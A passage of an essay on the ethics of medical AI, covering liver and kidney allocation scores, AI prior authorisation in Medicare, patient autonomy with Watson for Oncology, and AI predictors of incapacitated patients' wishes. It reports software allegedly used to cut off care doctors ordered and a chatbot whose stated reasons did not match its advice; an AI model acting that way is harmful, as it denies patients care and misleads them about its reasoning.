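| In total, with a transplant | 36.0 | 11.4 |
| **Gain over a lifetime** | **30.0** | **9.0** |

The 65-year-old gets the liver by a wide margin when the horizon *H* is five years, but the 30-year-old gets it when *H* is a lifetime. The patients, the liver and the medical predictions are the same in both rankings.

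Because of the short horizon, the largest gain the score can include is five years minus the time the patient would survive without a transplant. The 30-year-old would live for 3.5 of the next five years without one, so her score could include a gain of at most 1.5 years, even if the transplant gave her another fifty.

The same pattern appeared among real patients assessed for a transplant in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023. The score predicted a median gain of 1,317 days for those aged 60 or over and 706 days for those aged 25 to 49, although the two groups' liver disease was equally severe by standard measures. Narayanan and colleagues quote a Financial Times article in which Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, said that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

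A patient group had predicted this in 2015, three years before the scheme began, when it objected that a five-year cap undervalued the gain to younger patients. The developers had chosen five years because they had good data for that period but not for a longer one. Their technical reason was understandable, but the choice also settled a moral question about whose years of life count.

The cap also meant that half of the calculation hardly varied, because most groups of patients can expect to live about 4.5 of the first five years after a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures how soon people would die without a transplant. Officials presented the scheme as maximising benefit, but it was therefore close to a scheme based on need, which the UK had adopted largely by accident. Need is a respectable principle, and someone who holds it may think the 65-year-old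 should get the liver.

A lifetime horizon would not be a simple fix, because a forecast over 36 years is partly guesswork. Youth may also be a smaller advantage in practice than in the invented case. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared patients who had transplants with those who did not, and found an average gain of 4.93 years at ages 18 to 29, 6.43 at 30 to 49, 6.30 at 50 to 69, and 3.67 from 70 upwards. These averages also count only years gained within a limited period, so they must understate what the youngest gain, but they don't support a rule that younger patients always benefit more.

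### Cancer patients and the changes since 2022

A second fault lowered the apparent need of patients with liver cancer. One part of the score predicts survival on the waiting list, and it predicted that patients with cancer would live longer than otherwise similar patients without it. In the first three years of the scheme, patients with cancer rarely got livers through the score. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Lancet, 2023) used the scheme to argue for algorithms that patients and clinicians can understand.

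Narayanan and colleagues trace the fault to separate statistical models, built from separate data, for patients with and without cancer. Each model could look sensible by itself, and the absurdity appeared only when researchers ran the same patient through both. In a partial defence, a reader commented under their article that patients with cancer often have more stable livers and may do badly after an early transplant if the cancer returns. That could justify a lower priority for some of them, but not a prediction that cancer prolongs life.

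NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score's estimates in October 2022 to correct the problem. In May 2023 it also set the score's weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero. Neither change removed the five-year horizon.

A full review followed. In April 2025 a group of patient charities, in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), asked for independent experts to check the algorithm and for it to be published in a form the public could understand. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease often diagnosed in early adulthood. In its September response to the draft report, *NLOS*, the charity welcomed proposals for a score openly based on need that would include quality of life and no longer use age as an unadjusted variable. The review committee had finished by December 2025, when the work passed to a team responsible for implementing it, according to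 Manas (2025) in *Medical Director Bulletin*.

### What people want from a machine that ranks patients

Experts may build a value judgement into a score without noticing. One remedy is to ask the public for its values and train an AI on the answers. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) examined whether this could work for allocating kidneys. They interviewed 20 members of the American public, who imagined they were on a hospital committee writing the allocation rules. Participants said which facts about a patient should count, then chose between pairs of invented patients and explained their choices.

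Almost all participants wanted to exclude race, gender, religion and sexual orientation from decisions about who gets a kidney, but they disagreed about nearly everything else. Many gave priority to parents, while others thought this unfair to people without children. Some would count past drinking or smoking against a patient, either as a sign of how well the patient would look after the kidney or because they blamed the patient for it. When choosing between a patient with a dependent who would gain 10 years of life and a patient without one who would gain 20, twelve participants chose the first and eight chose the second.

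Individuals were not always consistent either. Four changed their minds during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements. Half used cut-offs or similar adjustments, such as treating one child and two children as equivalent. Many AI models of moral judgement add up a fixed weight for each fact, so they can't represent this kind of reasoning. The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, but the study still shows that some people reason this way.

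The participants hoped mainly for impartiality from AI. Some knew that they favoured people like themselves, such as other parents, and thought a machine might not. One wanted to follow the computer's answer and "not have to feel regret or guilt about it". They feared errors, bias against marginalised groups and decisions made without empathy. Thirteen thought AI could be useful, and 17 wanted cautious use with substantial human oversight. Many would leave the final decision to a person, and *AI‐Assisted Decision‐Making for End‐Stage Organ Failure* (Haller, Brazhnik and Fenton, 2025) takes the same position.

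That last wish is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. If a person makes the final decision, and people disagree as much as these 20 did, a patient's chance of getting a kidney depends on who is on duty. Empathy can make this worse, because people feel it for the patients they happen to know about. The psychologist Daniel Batson found that people would move a child they felt for up a waiting list, ahead of needier children. It makes more sense for a human to check for errors of fact, such as a wrong blood result, than to make a fresh moral judgement on every case.

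### Applying a rule and choosing one

People can delegate to a machine the job of applying a rule they have already chosen, or the job of choosing the rule. The premise about explicit rules supports only the first kind of delegation. Once a society has decided to rank patients by need, software can rank a whole national list at any hour, without favouring a patient whose surgeon is persuasive. Narayanan and colleagues think national matching is no longer feasible by hand. They also credit automation with forcing officials to write down their criteria, so that others can dispute them.

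Allocation may not require much AI. The old British score used a few blood measurements, and the new one uses conventional regression, a statistical method much older than language models. The fairness comes from applying the same explicit rule to everyone, so a more sophisticated model makes allocation fairer only if it predicts better.

The second job can pass to a machine, or to the people who build it, without anyone deciding that it should. This happened with the five-year horizon and with the American algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for illness. A language model would take this further. If a hospital asked it which of two patients should get the last intensive care bed, without specifying a principle, the model would have to apply one of its own, and might apply a different one the next day. An AI trained on public opinion would still depend on its developers' choices about whose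 opinions to collect and how to combine them.

Relying on calculation also favours principles based on things that are easy to count, such as years of life, over those based on things that are hard to quantify, such as blame or a donor's wish to help their own community. Narayanan and colleagues accept that maximising benefit may be the right aim, but they want it to be chosen through democratic debate rather than because it suits the software.

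### When a machine refuses to pay

Money is scarce too, and an insurer that pays for useless treatment has less left for useful treatment, so a refusal can be just. But while a liver denied to one patient goes to another, the money saved by refusing a month of nursing care may go to another patient, to lower premiums or to shareholders. Only the first of these is clearly fairness in sharing out care, though the other two are easily described that way.

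The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, software that estimates how long an older patient will need care after leaving hospital. Families sued the insurer UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used these estimates to cut off care that doctors had ordered. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers offer as an alternative to Medicare, the US government's insurance for older people. The government pays these insurers a set amount for each member, so refusing care can add to their profits.

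The families also allege that patients won over 90% of the appeals they brought, but that only about 0.2% of members appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure can't be the error rate for all refusals. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith proceed. UnitedHealth had told members in its policy documents that clinical staff or physicians would make the decisions. A similar suit against the insurer Humana also concerns nH Predict. Some states have since passed laws on automated refusals.

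Traditional Medicare began its own experiment on 1 January 2026, when the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model started in six states. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) ranks it among the programme's largest expansions of prior authorisation, which requires approval before treatment. Private companies use AI to help review requests for more than a dozen services, including steroid injections for back pain. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the model, has a serious reason for trying this. It cites an estimate that waste makes up 25% of health spending, and an unnecessary injection puts the patient at risk as well as wasting money.

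The problem is that CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for accuracy and speed. Hanson adds, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, that a clinician must review every denial and that a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. Suppose a company's share is 10%, an invented rate, and it wrongly refuses 100 injections costing $1,000 each. It would earn $10,000, or $9,000 if ten patients appealed and won, but nothing if it had approved the injections. The adjustment for accuracy protects patients only if CMS finds the other 90 errors.

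The early record is poor, though many of the problems are administrative. CMS letters described by Hanson show that in February the New Jersey contractor had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, despite a three-day limit. The Arizona contractor had sent no decision letters. CMS also questioned "denial patterns" in Washington state, where hospitals reported waiting four to eight weeks for approval of procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start.

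These letters became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, writes for the group that an earlier batch of records showed widespread delays and reports of harm to patients. Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review*, highlights 5,944 denials and a wait of 83 days. We can't tell from the number of denials how many were wrong, and Hanson notes that the CMS letters do not establish that anyone lost care they needed. The letters also don't show that the refusals were right, and CMS would have to show this before it could call the savings fair.

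WISeR is still running. Olsen (2026) reports in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* that the Senate voted 50 to 46 in July 2026 against taking up a resolution to repeal it, with the parties on opposite sides. A House committee had approved a ban on funding WISeR, but that bill stalled. Opponents will have another chance when the temporary law that funds the government expires on 11 December. If they fail, the model can continue until the end of 2031.

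### Four conditions for a fair process

People who disagree about need and benefit may still agree on how to make the decision. In the late 1990s, the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a test for such procedures, accountability for reasonableness, with American health insurers in mind. The test has four conditions. The decision and the reasons for it must be public. The reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to sharing out care. Patients must be able to appeal, and officials must revise the rule when new evidence or arguments justify it. Finally, someone must enforce the other three conditions.

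| Condition | UK liver score, before the review's reforms | Medicare's WISeR |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Published method, but patients struggled to learn how it affected them | Each company runs its own proprietary algorithm |
| Relevant reasons | Survival is relevant; a cap chosen for lack of data is not | Avoiding useless care is relevant; a contractor's fee is not |
| Appeal | None against a patient's priority | Available, and a successful appeal costs the company its payment |
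| Enforcement | Regular monitoring, but slow correction | CMS demanded fixes and threatened to withhold pay |

The liver score fell short on publicity mostly because of the National Health Service's attitude to explaining it. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient in the Financial Times investigation, asked the service to explain the score and was repeatedly told she wouldn't understand it. She worked out how it treated younger patients from an online calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team. Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics* reports a lobbyist's concern that WISeR's use of several private algorithms could give inconsistent results across states. Patients would need to see the algorithms to check for this.

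Enforcement has been weak in both countries. In September 2025, PSC Support complained that changes to the liver scheme which its advisers had agreed had still not been made after more than five years. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before it took effect. Hanson quotes the office's finding that the launch document "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies.

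The four conditions require people to choose the rule in public beforehand, and people with the power to change a result when a patient challenges it, but they don't require a doctor to approve each ranking. Liver patients have to challenge a result early, because an appeal is useless once the organ has been transplanted into someone else. This is difficult with the current score, which isn't calculated until there is a donor. Patients could see a score based on their need alone throughout the wait, and PSC Support considers this necessary for an effective appeal.

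## Patient autonomy and whose values choose the treatment

A society has to rank patients who need a liver transplant by a common rule because they compete for the same organs. Cancer patients choosing between treatments rarely compete so directly. If one chooses the harshest treatment and another the gentlest, neither deprives the other, so fairness gives little reason to impose the same goal on both.

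The autonomy objection to medical AI starts from the fact that nobody can rank treatments from medical facts alone. A ranking has to weigh length of life against its quality, and possible benefits against risks and burdens. Patients weigh these differently, and each patient's own judgment has authority over their care. A machine that ranks treatments by a preset goal therefore replaces the patient's priorities with that goal, even if all its predictions are correct.

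Rosalind McDougall, a bioethicist at the University of Melbourne, raised this objection in 2019 against Watson for Oncology, IBM's software for advising cancer doctors. According to *Ethics of medical AI*, by Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, Watson used facts from a patient's record to sort the possible treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended). It ranked them by disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without signs of the cancer. McDougall objected that the values behind the ranking were not the patient's. She also objected that nothing in the system prompted doctors or patients to notice that values were involved, so they might think the computer was simply "figuring out the right answer". In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci quotes both objections and disputes them.

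### One cancer, two patients

Suppose Ana and Ruth have the same advanced cancer and the same two options. Ana has young children and wants as much time with them as she can get, even if she spends much of it in bed. Ruth dreads hospitals and wants to be well enough to work in her garden. Let *q* be how much a month of serious illness is worth to a patient, as a fraction of what a month in reasonable health is worth to her. Suppose *q* is 0.9 for Ana and 0.1 for Ruth.

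| | Harsh treatment | Gentle treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Expected months in reasonable health | 10 | 13 |
| Expected months of serious illness | 14 | 2 |
| Score by length of life alone | **24** | 15 |
| Ana's score | **22.6** | 14.8 |
| Ruth's score | 11.4 | **13.2** |

Each score is the number of healthy months plus *q* times the number of ill months. The harsh treatment scores higher when 10 + 14*q* is greater than 13 + 2*q*, or when *q* is above 0.25. A machine that maximises length of life in effect sets *q* at 1 for everybody. It therefore gives both Ana and Ruth the harsh treatment, which Ana would choose and Ruth would refuse, although it makes no medical mistake about either of them.

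A system that asked each patient for one number at the start would miss priorities that don't fit a single number or that change during treatment. If Ana mainly wanted to attend a wedding in 18 months' time, her chance of being alive and well on that day would matter more than any average. Ruth might find after a few weeks of treatment that illness bothers her less than she expected.

Agreement with doctors can't reveal this kind of error. In an Indian study that Di Nucci and colleagues describe, Watson agreed with a group of cancer specialists in 96.4% of lung cancer cases, meaning that the specialists' choice was among Watson's green or amber options. If the doctors also favoured length of life, their recommendations would have served Ruth no better than Watson's.

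### Autonomous machines or badly designed ones

Watson only gave advice, which puts it at level A1 on Liu and Liu's scale, and the doctor and patient made the decision. McDougall's objection therefore applies to machines that only advise and is not specific to autonomous ones. In *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, her reply to Di Nucci, McDougall (2019) wrote that systems like Watson create both risks and opportunities for shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient decide together. She wanted them to be "value-flexible", so that each patient's values could shape the ranking.

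Di Nucci thinks machine learning can already deliver this. In his view, a system can take a patient's values as an input along with the test results, and can handle such variety better than an overworked oncologist. He adds that advising differs from deciding, and that doctors have always been able to sway patients by how they present the options, so people should not worry about this only when a machine does it.

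The distinction between advising and deciding is a good defence of Watson, but it doesn't help defend full delegation. Di Nucci says that handing over the decision could be ethically problematic, because respect for autonomy requires patients to take part in deciding. Only his point about inputs applies to a machine that acts alone. If the machine uses Ruth's *q* instead of its own, it chooses the gentle treatment. So the autonomy objection, where it concerns preset goals, is an objection to bad design.

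Di Nucci ends by worrying that his own solution, mixing the patient's values into the calculation, could make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. If Ruth saw only a final score of 13.2, she could not tell how much of it came from her tumour and how much from her answers to a questionnaire. A designer could avoid this by showing the predictions and the weighing separately, as the table does. Ruth could then raise her *q* from 0.1 to 0.3, see the harsh treatment move ahead, and consider which value is more accurate.

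A better input does not settle everything, however. Imagine that a machine worked out Ruth's priorities correctly from her messages and medical records, and started the gentle treatment without asking her. She would get what she would have chosen, but patient autonomy is the authority to decide, and she decided nothing. What she lacked was a chance to say yes or no. A machine can offer her that chance without any clinician authorising the case, as Utah's renewal software does when a patient asks for more pills. (A patient who cannot speak for herself is a harder case.)

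Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest a way to measure part of this. Researchers who study decision aids, the tools that help patients compare treatments, already check for value-congruence, meaning that the chosen option matches what the patient says is important. The same test could compare patients treated only by an AI with patients who saw a doctor, and it would be much more relevant to autonomy than another test of diagnosis. But the machine that guessed Ruth's wishes would get a perfect score, so the test can show that a decision fits the patient but not whether the patient made it.

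Many patients also have no settled preference. They work out what they want while talking to someone, and that person or AI can influence what they decide. An AI could give Ruth an hour for this conversation, while her oncologist has ten minutes. It could also nudge her towards one option by the order of its questions, and if every hospital used the same model, it would nudge every patient the same way.

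### Consent to a recommendation nobody can explain

Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, raise a problem that would remain even if a machine used the patient's own values. They assume AI will become more accurate than doctors and infer that doctors will then have a duty to follow it, as a general practitioner follows a specialist. But the most accurate systems may be black boxes, whose workings nobody can explain. A doctor who follows one can't tell the patient why it recommends a treatment, so the patient can't make an informed decision.

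In one example, a network trained on the records of millions of patients recommends that a woman called Mary have both breasts removed. It gives chemotherapy and hormone treatment much lower chances of success. Mary strongly prefers hormone treatment. Her doctor can explain the side effects of each option but cannot say why the network scored hormone treatment so low.

The missing reason could change Mary's decision. Hormone treatment may have scored badly because many earlier patients found the side effects unpleasant and stopped taking it. In that case, the low score may not apply to her if she is determined to continue. But her determination won't help if the score reflects the biology of her tumour. She has to choose without knowing which explanation is correct.

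The philosopher Alex John London had already pointed out that doctors often prescribe treatments that work for reasons nobody understands. Bjerring and Busch reply that a doctor can at least describe who took part in a drug's trials and how researchers tested it. But a network may base its prediction on hundreds of variables, such as education, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy, combined in a way that makes no sense to anyone.

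This reply is weaker than it looks, because researchers can run a trial of a black box without understanding it, by comparing patients who follow its recommendations with patients who don't. Mary's doctor could then describe that trial just as he would describe a drug trial. Bjerring and Busch rule this out by adding the assumption that nobody can practicably test the network's predictions in a controlled experiment, and they accept that their cases are extreme. A trial would still not explain why Mary's preferred treatment scored so low, because it would show only that following the network leads to better outcomes on average.

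Unlike the networks in this example, language models can give reasons for a recommendation in plain words. But the reasons may not match the recommendation, as with ChatGPT Health's advice on the patient with worsening asthma.

A doctor's approval does not solve the problem of opacity either. Bjerring and Busch discuss AI that aids doctors and set aside systems that replace them, so Mary always has a doctor she can question. Di Nucci and colleagues compare a doctor who says "It's what I recommend" with one who says "It's what Watson recommends". They think neither answer is good enough for informed consent, but a patient can challenge the doctor who takes ownership of the advice, whereas the other doctor defers to an absent authority.

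A patient who delegates a decision to an autonomous service also needs to consent to how the decision gets made, in addition to the treatment itself. To do that knowingly, Ruth would need to learn that no clinician will check her case, what goal the ranking serves, how often the system is wrong and how to reach a person. Doctors' legal duty to disclose is a separate matter. *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) examines how existing American case law on informed consent applies to medical AI. Disclosure may achieve little if patients stop reading. *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (Ploug and Holm, 2023) cites studies in which consent became a habit, partly because people had to give it to get something they wanted.

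### Who loses the choice

"AI will take away our autonomy" can mean that patients lose the choice, that doctors lose it, or that humanity does. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while the others are false.

In *Between Theoretical and Empirical Ethics of Healthcare Artificial Intelligence*, Jensen and Bjerring (2026) find that official guidance commonly makes a similar set of demands: that AI respect the autonomy of patients and doctors, that humans oversee it, and that it never have final authority. They note that someone could accept one of these demands and reject another, and they test all three on breast cancer screening in Denmark.

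Denmark invites women aged 50 to 69 for breast X-rays. Traditionally, two radiologists read each set of images without seeing each other's verdict, and if they disagree, the case goes to a conference for a third reading. In the Capital Region, AI has replaced the first radiologist for images it scores as low risk. Its verdict counts as much as a human's, and the remaining radiologist cannot see or overrule it. Disagreements still go to the conference.

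Jensen and Bjerring rightly conclude that the radiologist has lost some freedom of judgement. But a radiologist could not overrule a human colleague either, and a human still reads every image, so the AI is far from fully autonomous. The women have lost almost no autonomy, because the X-ray takes about five minutes and never included a consultation, and they can still decline to attend. Jensen and Bjerring argue that faster readings shorten an anxious wait for results, so the women may even benefit.

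It is less convincing as proof that such systems are ethically acceptable. Jensen and Bjerring infer this largely from the fact that Danish health authorities have adopted and promoted the AI reader, which shows that institutions accept it. To find out whether the women accept it too, Jensen and Bjerring would need to ask them whether they know about the AI and whether they mind.

The arguments about values and reasons mostly support the claim about patients. A preset goal harms Ruth whether it comes from software or from a doctor who believes in fighting to the end. If her doctor gave up all authority to a machine that followed her wishes, she would have more control than before. Doctors may still need authority to keep a machine under control, but that is a separate argument from whose values should determine the treatment.

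The claim about humanity depends on an effect across many patients at once, and Di Nucci and colleagues describe part of one. Doctors and patients had long debated whether survival should be the main goal of cancer treatment, and when IBM built disease-free survival into Watson, it made one side of that debate the default. Companies also have a reason to prefer goals that are easy to measure. But this moves power from patients and doctors to a company, which is still run by people. Humanity would lose the choice only if machines set the goals of medicine themselves, or if people became unable to change the goals they had set.

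Individual consent can't prevent that kind of loss. A million patients could each agree, for good reasons, to let the same system decide, and together create a form of medicine that none of them voted for. Ruth could also lose control over her treatment even if her country voted for autonomous AI by a large majority.

### A right to refuse the machine

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have proposed that patients should have a right to refuse AI diagnosis and treatment planning. A patient could insist that a physician alone make the diagnosis or plan, although the hospital could still use equipment that contains AI. They defended the right partly because physicians help patients form their preferences, and partly because AI can be biased and opaque. By 2023 they thought it was best justified as a political right, which lets citizens act on concerns about AI's place in a future society, provided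 those concerns are rational and suitable for public debate.

That condition is odd for a patient's right. A patient may refuse an operation for a bad reason or no reason, and doctors have to respect the refusal. If patient autonomy includes the right to refuse AI, Ruth should not have to defend her views about society before she can use it.

The better reason to limit the right to refuse AI is that refusing it takes up a doctor's time, whereas refusing an operation frees a surgeon's. If 1,000 of a clinic's 10,000 patients insisted on a 15-minute appointment with a doctor instead, they would need 250 hours, or about six weeks of one doctor's full-time work. A city clinic could probably manage that, but in a district without doctors, patients who refused AI would go without care. The right could also become less valuable over time if doctors lose their skills as AI takes over their work.

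Ploug and Holm see other weaknesses in refusing AI. Refusal protects a patient from the AI's errors but doesn't correct them, and the patient also loses the AI's benefits. As those benefits grow, fewer people will be willing to give them up. Ploug and Holm therefore argue for a right to a second opinion, which the health system would have to provide and which could come from another, independent AI.

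A second opinion is good protection against a wrong diagnosis, although different AI models often make the same mistakes. It does little for a patient when the AI is pursuing the wrong goal for her. If two systems both maximise length of life, she may get the same recommendation from both, so a right to change the goal would help her more.

Their proposals still include a right to refuse. In a talk, Holm (2024) listed a right to receive "human only" care. The Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination* reports that a later commentary, led by Ploug, calls for rights to an explanation, to give or withdraw consent, and to a second opinion. European data protection law already gives people a right against automated decisions, and van Kolfschooten (2024) applies that right to medicine in the *Medical Law Review*.

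### Wanting the machine and no doctor

Some patients would rather avoid the doctor. A man may find it easier to describe a sexual problem to software, and a woman whose doctors have dismissed her pain for years may prefer software that has no history with her. If respect for autonomy lets patients refuse a machine, it seems to let them refuse a human doctor too.

Ploug and Holm sketch a right to be offered AI diagnosis where the AI can't explain itself as a physician would, so a lack of explanation would not be enough to keep the technology from a patient who wants it. This right would not by itself entitle the patient to care without a doctor.

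Patients can refuse any treatment, but they can't demand any treatment they like. The limits exist partly to protect other people, since taking antibiotics needlessly, for example, helps resistant bacteria spread. A patient who wants a machine instead of a doctor therefore has a strong claim to its advice, but a weaker claim to a prescription on its authority. The claim to a prescription depends on whether the machine applies the limits as well as a doctor would.

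Supporters of delegation can answer that doctors use these limits for much more than protecting others. In much of medicine, patients need a doctor's permission to get a drug, a test or an appointment with a specialist. For example, a patient whose prescription expires may have to come in for a check-up they don't want. On this argument, AI frees patients from gatekeepers, and people are mistaken to think that requiring a doctor to approve each decision protects patient autonomy, because it restricts it.

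The case for letting patients get treatment without a doctor's approval is strong, especially for patients who are bad at persuading doctors or whom doctors tend not to believe. But software can also stand in a patient's way. Utah's renewal software refers some requests to a doctor, whatever the patient wants, and the families suing UnitedHealth describe software as the gatekeeper that cut off their care. A patient can explain special circumstances to a doctor, but software that follows fixed rules may have no way to consider them. Replacing the doctor therefore gives patients more freedom only if the software's criteria are looser than the doctor's, or if patients can see and challenge them.

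AI can weaken gatekeepers even when no decisions are delegated to it. If Ruth asks a chatbot about her options the night before her appointment, she arrives knowing that a gentle treatment exists and how many months of life she would lose by choosing it. Her oncologist still has to authorise it, but will find it harder to present the harsh treatment as the only choice.

### What patients say they want

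Recent studies of public opinion find that people are hopeful about AI in medicine but want humans to stay involved. Ryan, Sielaff and colleagues (2026), in *Community perspectives on health AI*, summarise earlier American research in which people were moderately optimistic about AI but preferred clinicians to make decisions about their care. Because most people know little about medical AI, Ryan and colleagues doubt that surveys capture informed opinions. So in 2024 they brought together 159 Michigan residents for five online sessions of five and a half hours each, with expert talks, a booklet and small-group discussions.

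The participants hoped for faster and more accurate diagnoses, shorter waits and less paperwork. They wanted to know when and how AI is used in their care, how it reaches decisions and who is responsible for it. These wishes matter for informed consent, since patients can't refuse a system they don't know is there.

The researchers reported themes from the sessions rather than percentages, and analysed 10 of the 25 group discussions in depth. They recruited widely, and 40% of participants had household incomes below $50,000. But 47% worked in healthcare, which may have affected how they felt about replacing healthcare workers with AI.

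For *Cautious optimism* (2025), Townsend, Hodge and colleagues questioned 20 people in Britain, 17 of whom identified with at least one minority or marginalised group. All 20 had concerns, including harm to human autonomy, alienation and worse care. The researchers chose participants to get a wide range of views, so the sample can't show how common each view is. They asked participants to think about DAISY, a system that assesses emergency patients and passes its findings to a practitioner, who approves, changes or rejects them. The study therefore provides little evidence of how people would feel if no practitioner reviewed the findings.

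Both teams collected their data in 2024, before Utah's pilots began and before the strongest current models existed. People may also have compared AI with an attentive, unhurried doctor. Someone who prefers that doctor to AI might still prefer AI to a three-month wait, or to a doctor who approves the AI's orders without reading them.

Public preferences are good evidence of what a service should disclose and how many people would use a right to refuse, but they can't settle what an individual should get. If 90% of patients want a doctor to choose with them, that doesn't justify forcing a doctor on the other 10%, or a machine on the 90%. Patients also differ in how much they want to take part in decisions, as Bjerring and Busch acknowledge for cancer. Researchers could learn more by offering real patients a choice between an autonomous service and a doctor, and stating the waiting time, price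 and error rate of each. They could then ask the patients again after treatment whether the decision had been theirs.

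## Deciding for patients who cannot speak for themselves

Suppose Tom, aged 58, has had a cardiac arrest and is unconscious on a ventilator. His doctors expect him to survive if they continue treatment, but with brain damage so severe that he will need help with everything and may not recognise his family. He left no written instructions. His wife believes he would want to live, but his brother disagrees. The decision should still follow Tom's own values, but nobody can ask him what they are.

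According to *I Wish I Knew*, a study of what older people know about their partners' wishes, most deaths in intensive care follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life support, and very few of the patients can take part in that decision.

### How well relatives know the patient's wishes

In much of the world, relatives are supposed to use substituted judgement, which means deciding for an incapacitated patient as that patient would have decided. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into a factual question about what the patient would have chosen and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. When nobody knows the answer, doctors and relatives usually decide according to the patient's best interests.

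Relatives often misjudge what treatment a patient would want. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 review of 16 studies. In these studies, patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and relatives or other surrogates separately guessed their answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not help. Several studies found that doctors were less accurate than surrogates.

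Raw percentages can also make relatives look better informed than they are. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs considered whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Surrogates guessed correctly in 192 cases, or 96%. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed "yes" would have scored 97.5%. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

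κ = (*A* − *C*)/(1 − *C*)

Here *A* is the observed agreement and *C* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side's answer is "yes". Kappa is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the stroke drug, *A* is 0.96 and *C* is about 0.95, so kappa is only 0.18. It was lower in the study's other scenarios, with a low of −0.02.

### From group statistics to a model of one person

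Shalowitz and colleagues tested whether a crude rule could predict patients' wishes as well as their surrogates could. The rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. On a set of fairly easy scenarios, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%, although the rule used no information about the individual patient.

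Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into the patient preference predictor in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, attitudes and experiences, and ask what treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate the probability that someone like Tom would want to stay on the ventilator.

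*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024) proposes a preference predictor for each individual. Engineers would further train a language model on material by or about Tom, such as emails, social media posts, medical records and transcripts of conversations with his doctors. The material could also include his earlier answers to questionnaires or games that made him choose between, say, a longer life and less pain. The model would predict which treatment Tom would want, how sure he would be, and how he would want others to decide, including how much say his wife should have.

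Researchers can't check such a prediction against what Tom wants now. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, suggest asking healthy people about imagined cases and comparing their answers with predictions by relatives and by the machine. Researchers could also study people shortly before they lose capacity, and ask them again if they recover. But *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably.

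Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* describes a University of Washington project that uses data from Harborview, a Seattle hospital. The researcher can verify a prediction of a patient's wishes only if the patient survives and later confirms it, so the test leaves out everyone who died, including any patient whose treatment doctors wrongly withdrew.

### What the tests have found

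Two critics of the personalised predictor, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, helped build the first preference predictor to use machine learning. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used facts likely to be in a medical record, and a third added richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted the participants' wishes better than their partners did, but the best accuracy was 70.6%, so nearly three in ten predictions were wrong.

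By April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not finished their own prototype of a language model trained on a person's writings, so the evidence for such models comes from related tests. In the most impressive, researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind gave language models interviews with 1,052 people and asked the models to answer a social survey as each person would. The models matched people's answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own when they repeated the survey two weeks later. Earp and colleagues compare this figure favourably with relatives' accuracy, but it is relative to people's own consistency. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, a model at 85% of that level would match only 68%.

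Other tests are less encouraging. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers showed language models 20 of a person's choices about which patient should receive a kidney. The examples barely helped the models predict that person's other choices, although a small neural network trained on the same examples predicted 82% correctly in one version of the test. The models may improve, but this result is a reason not to assume that a model that imitates Tom fluently can predict what he would choose.

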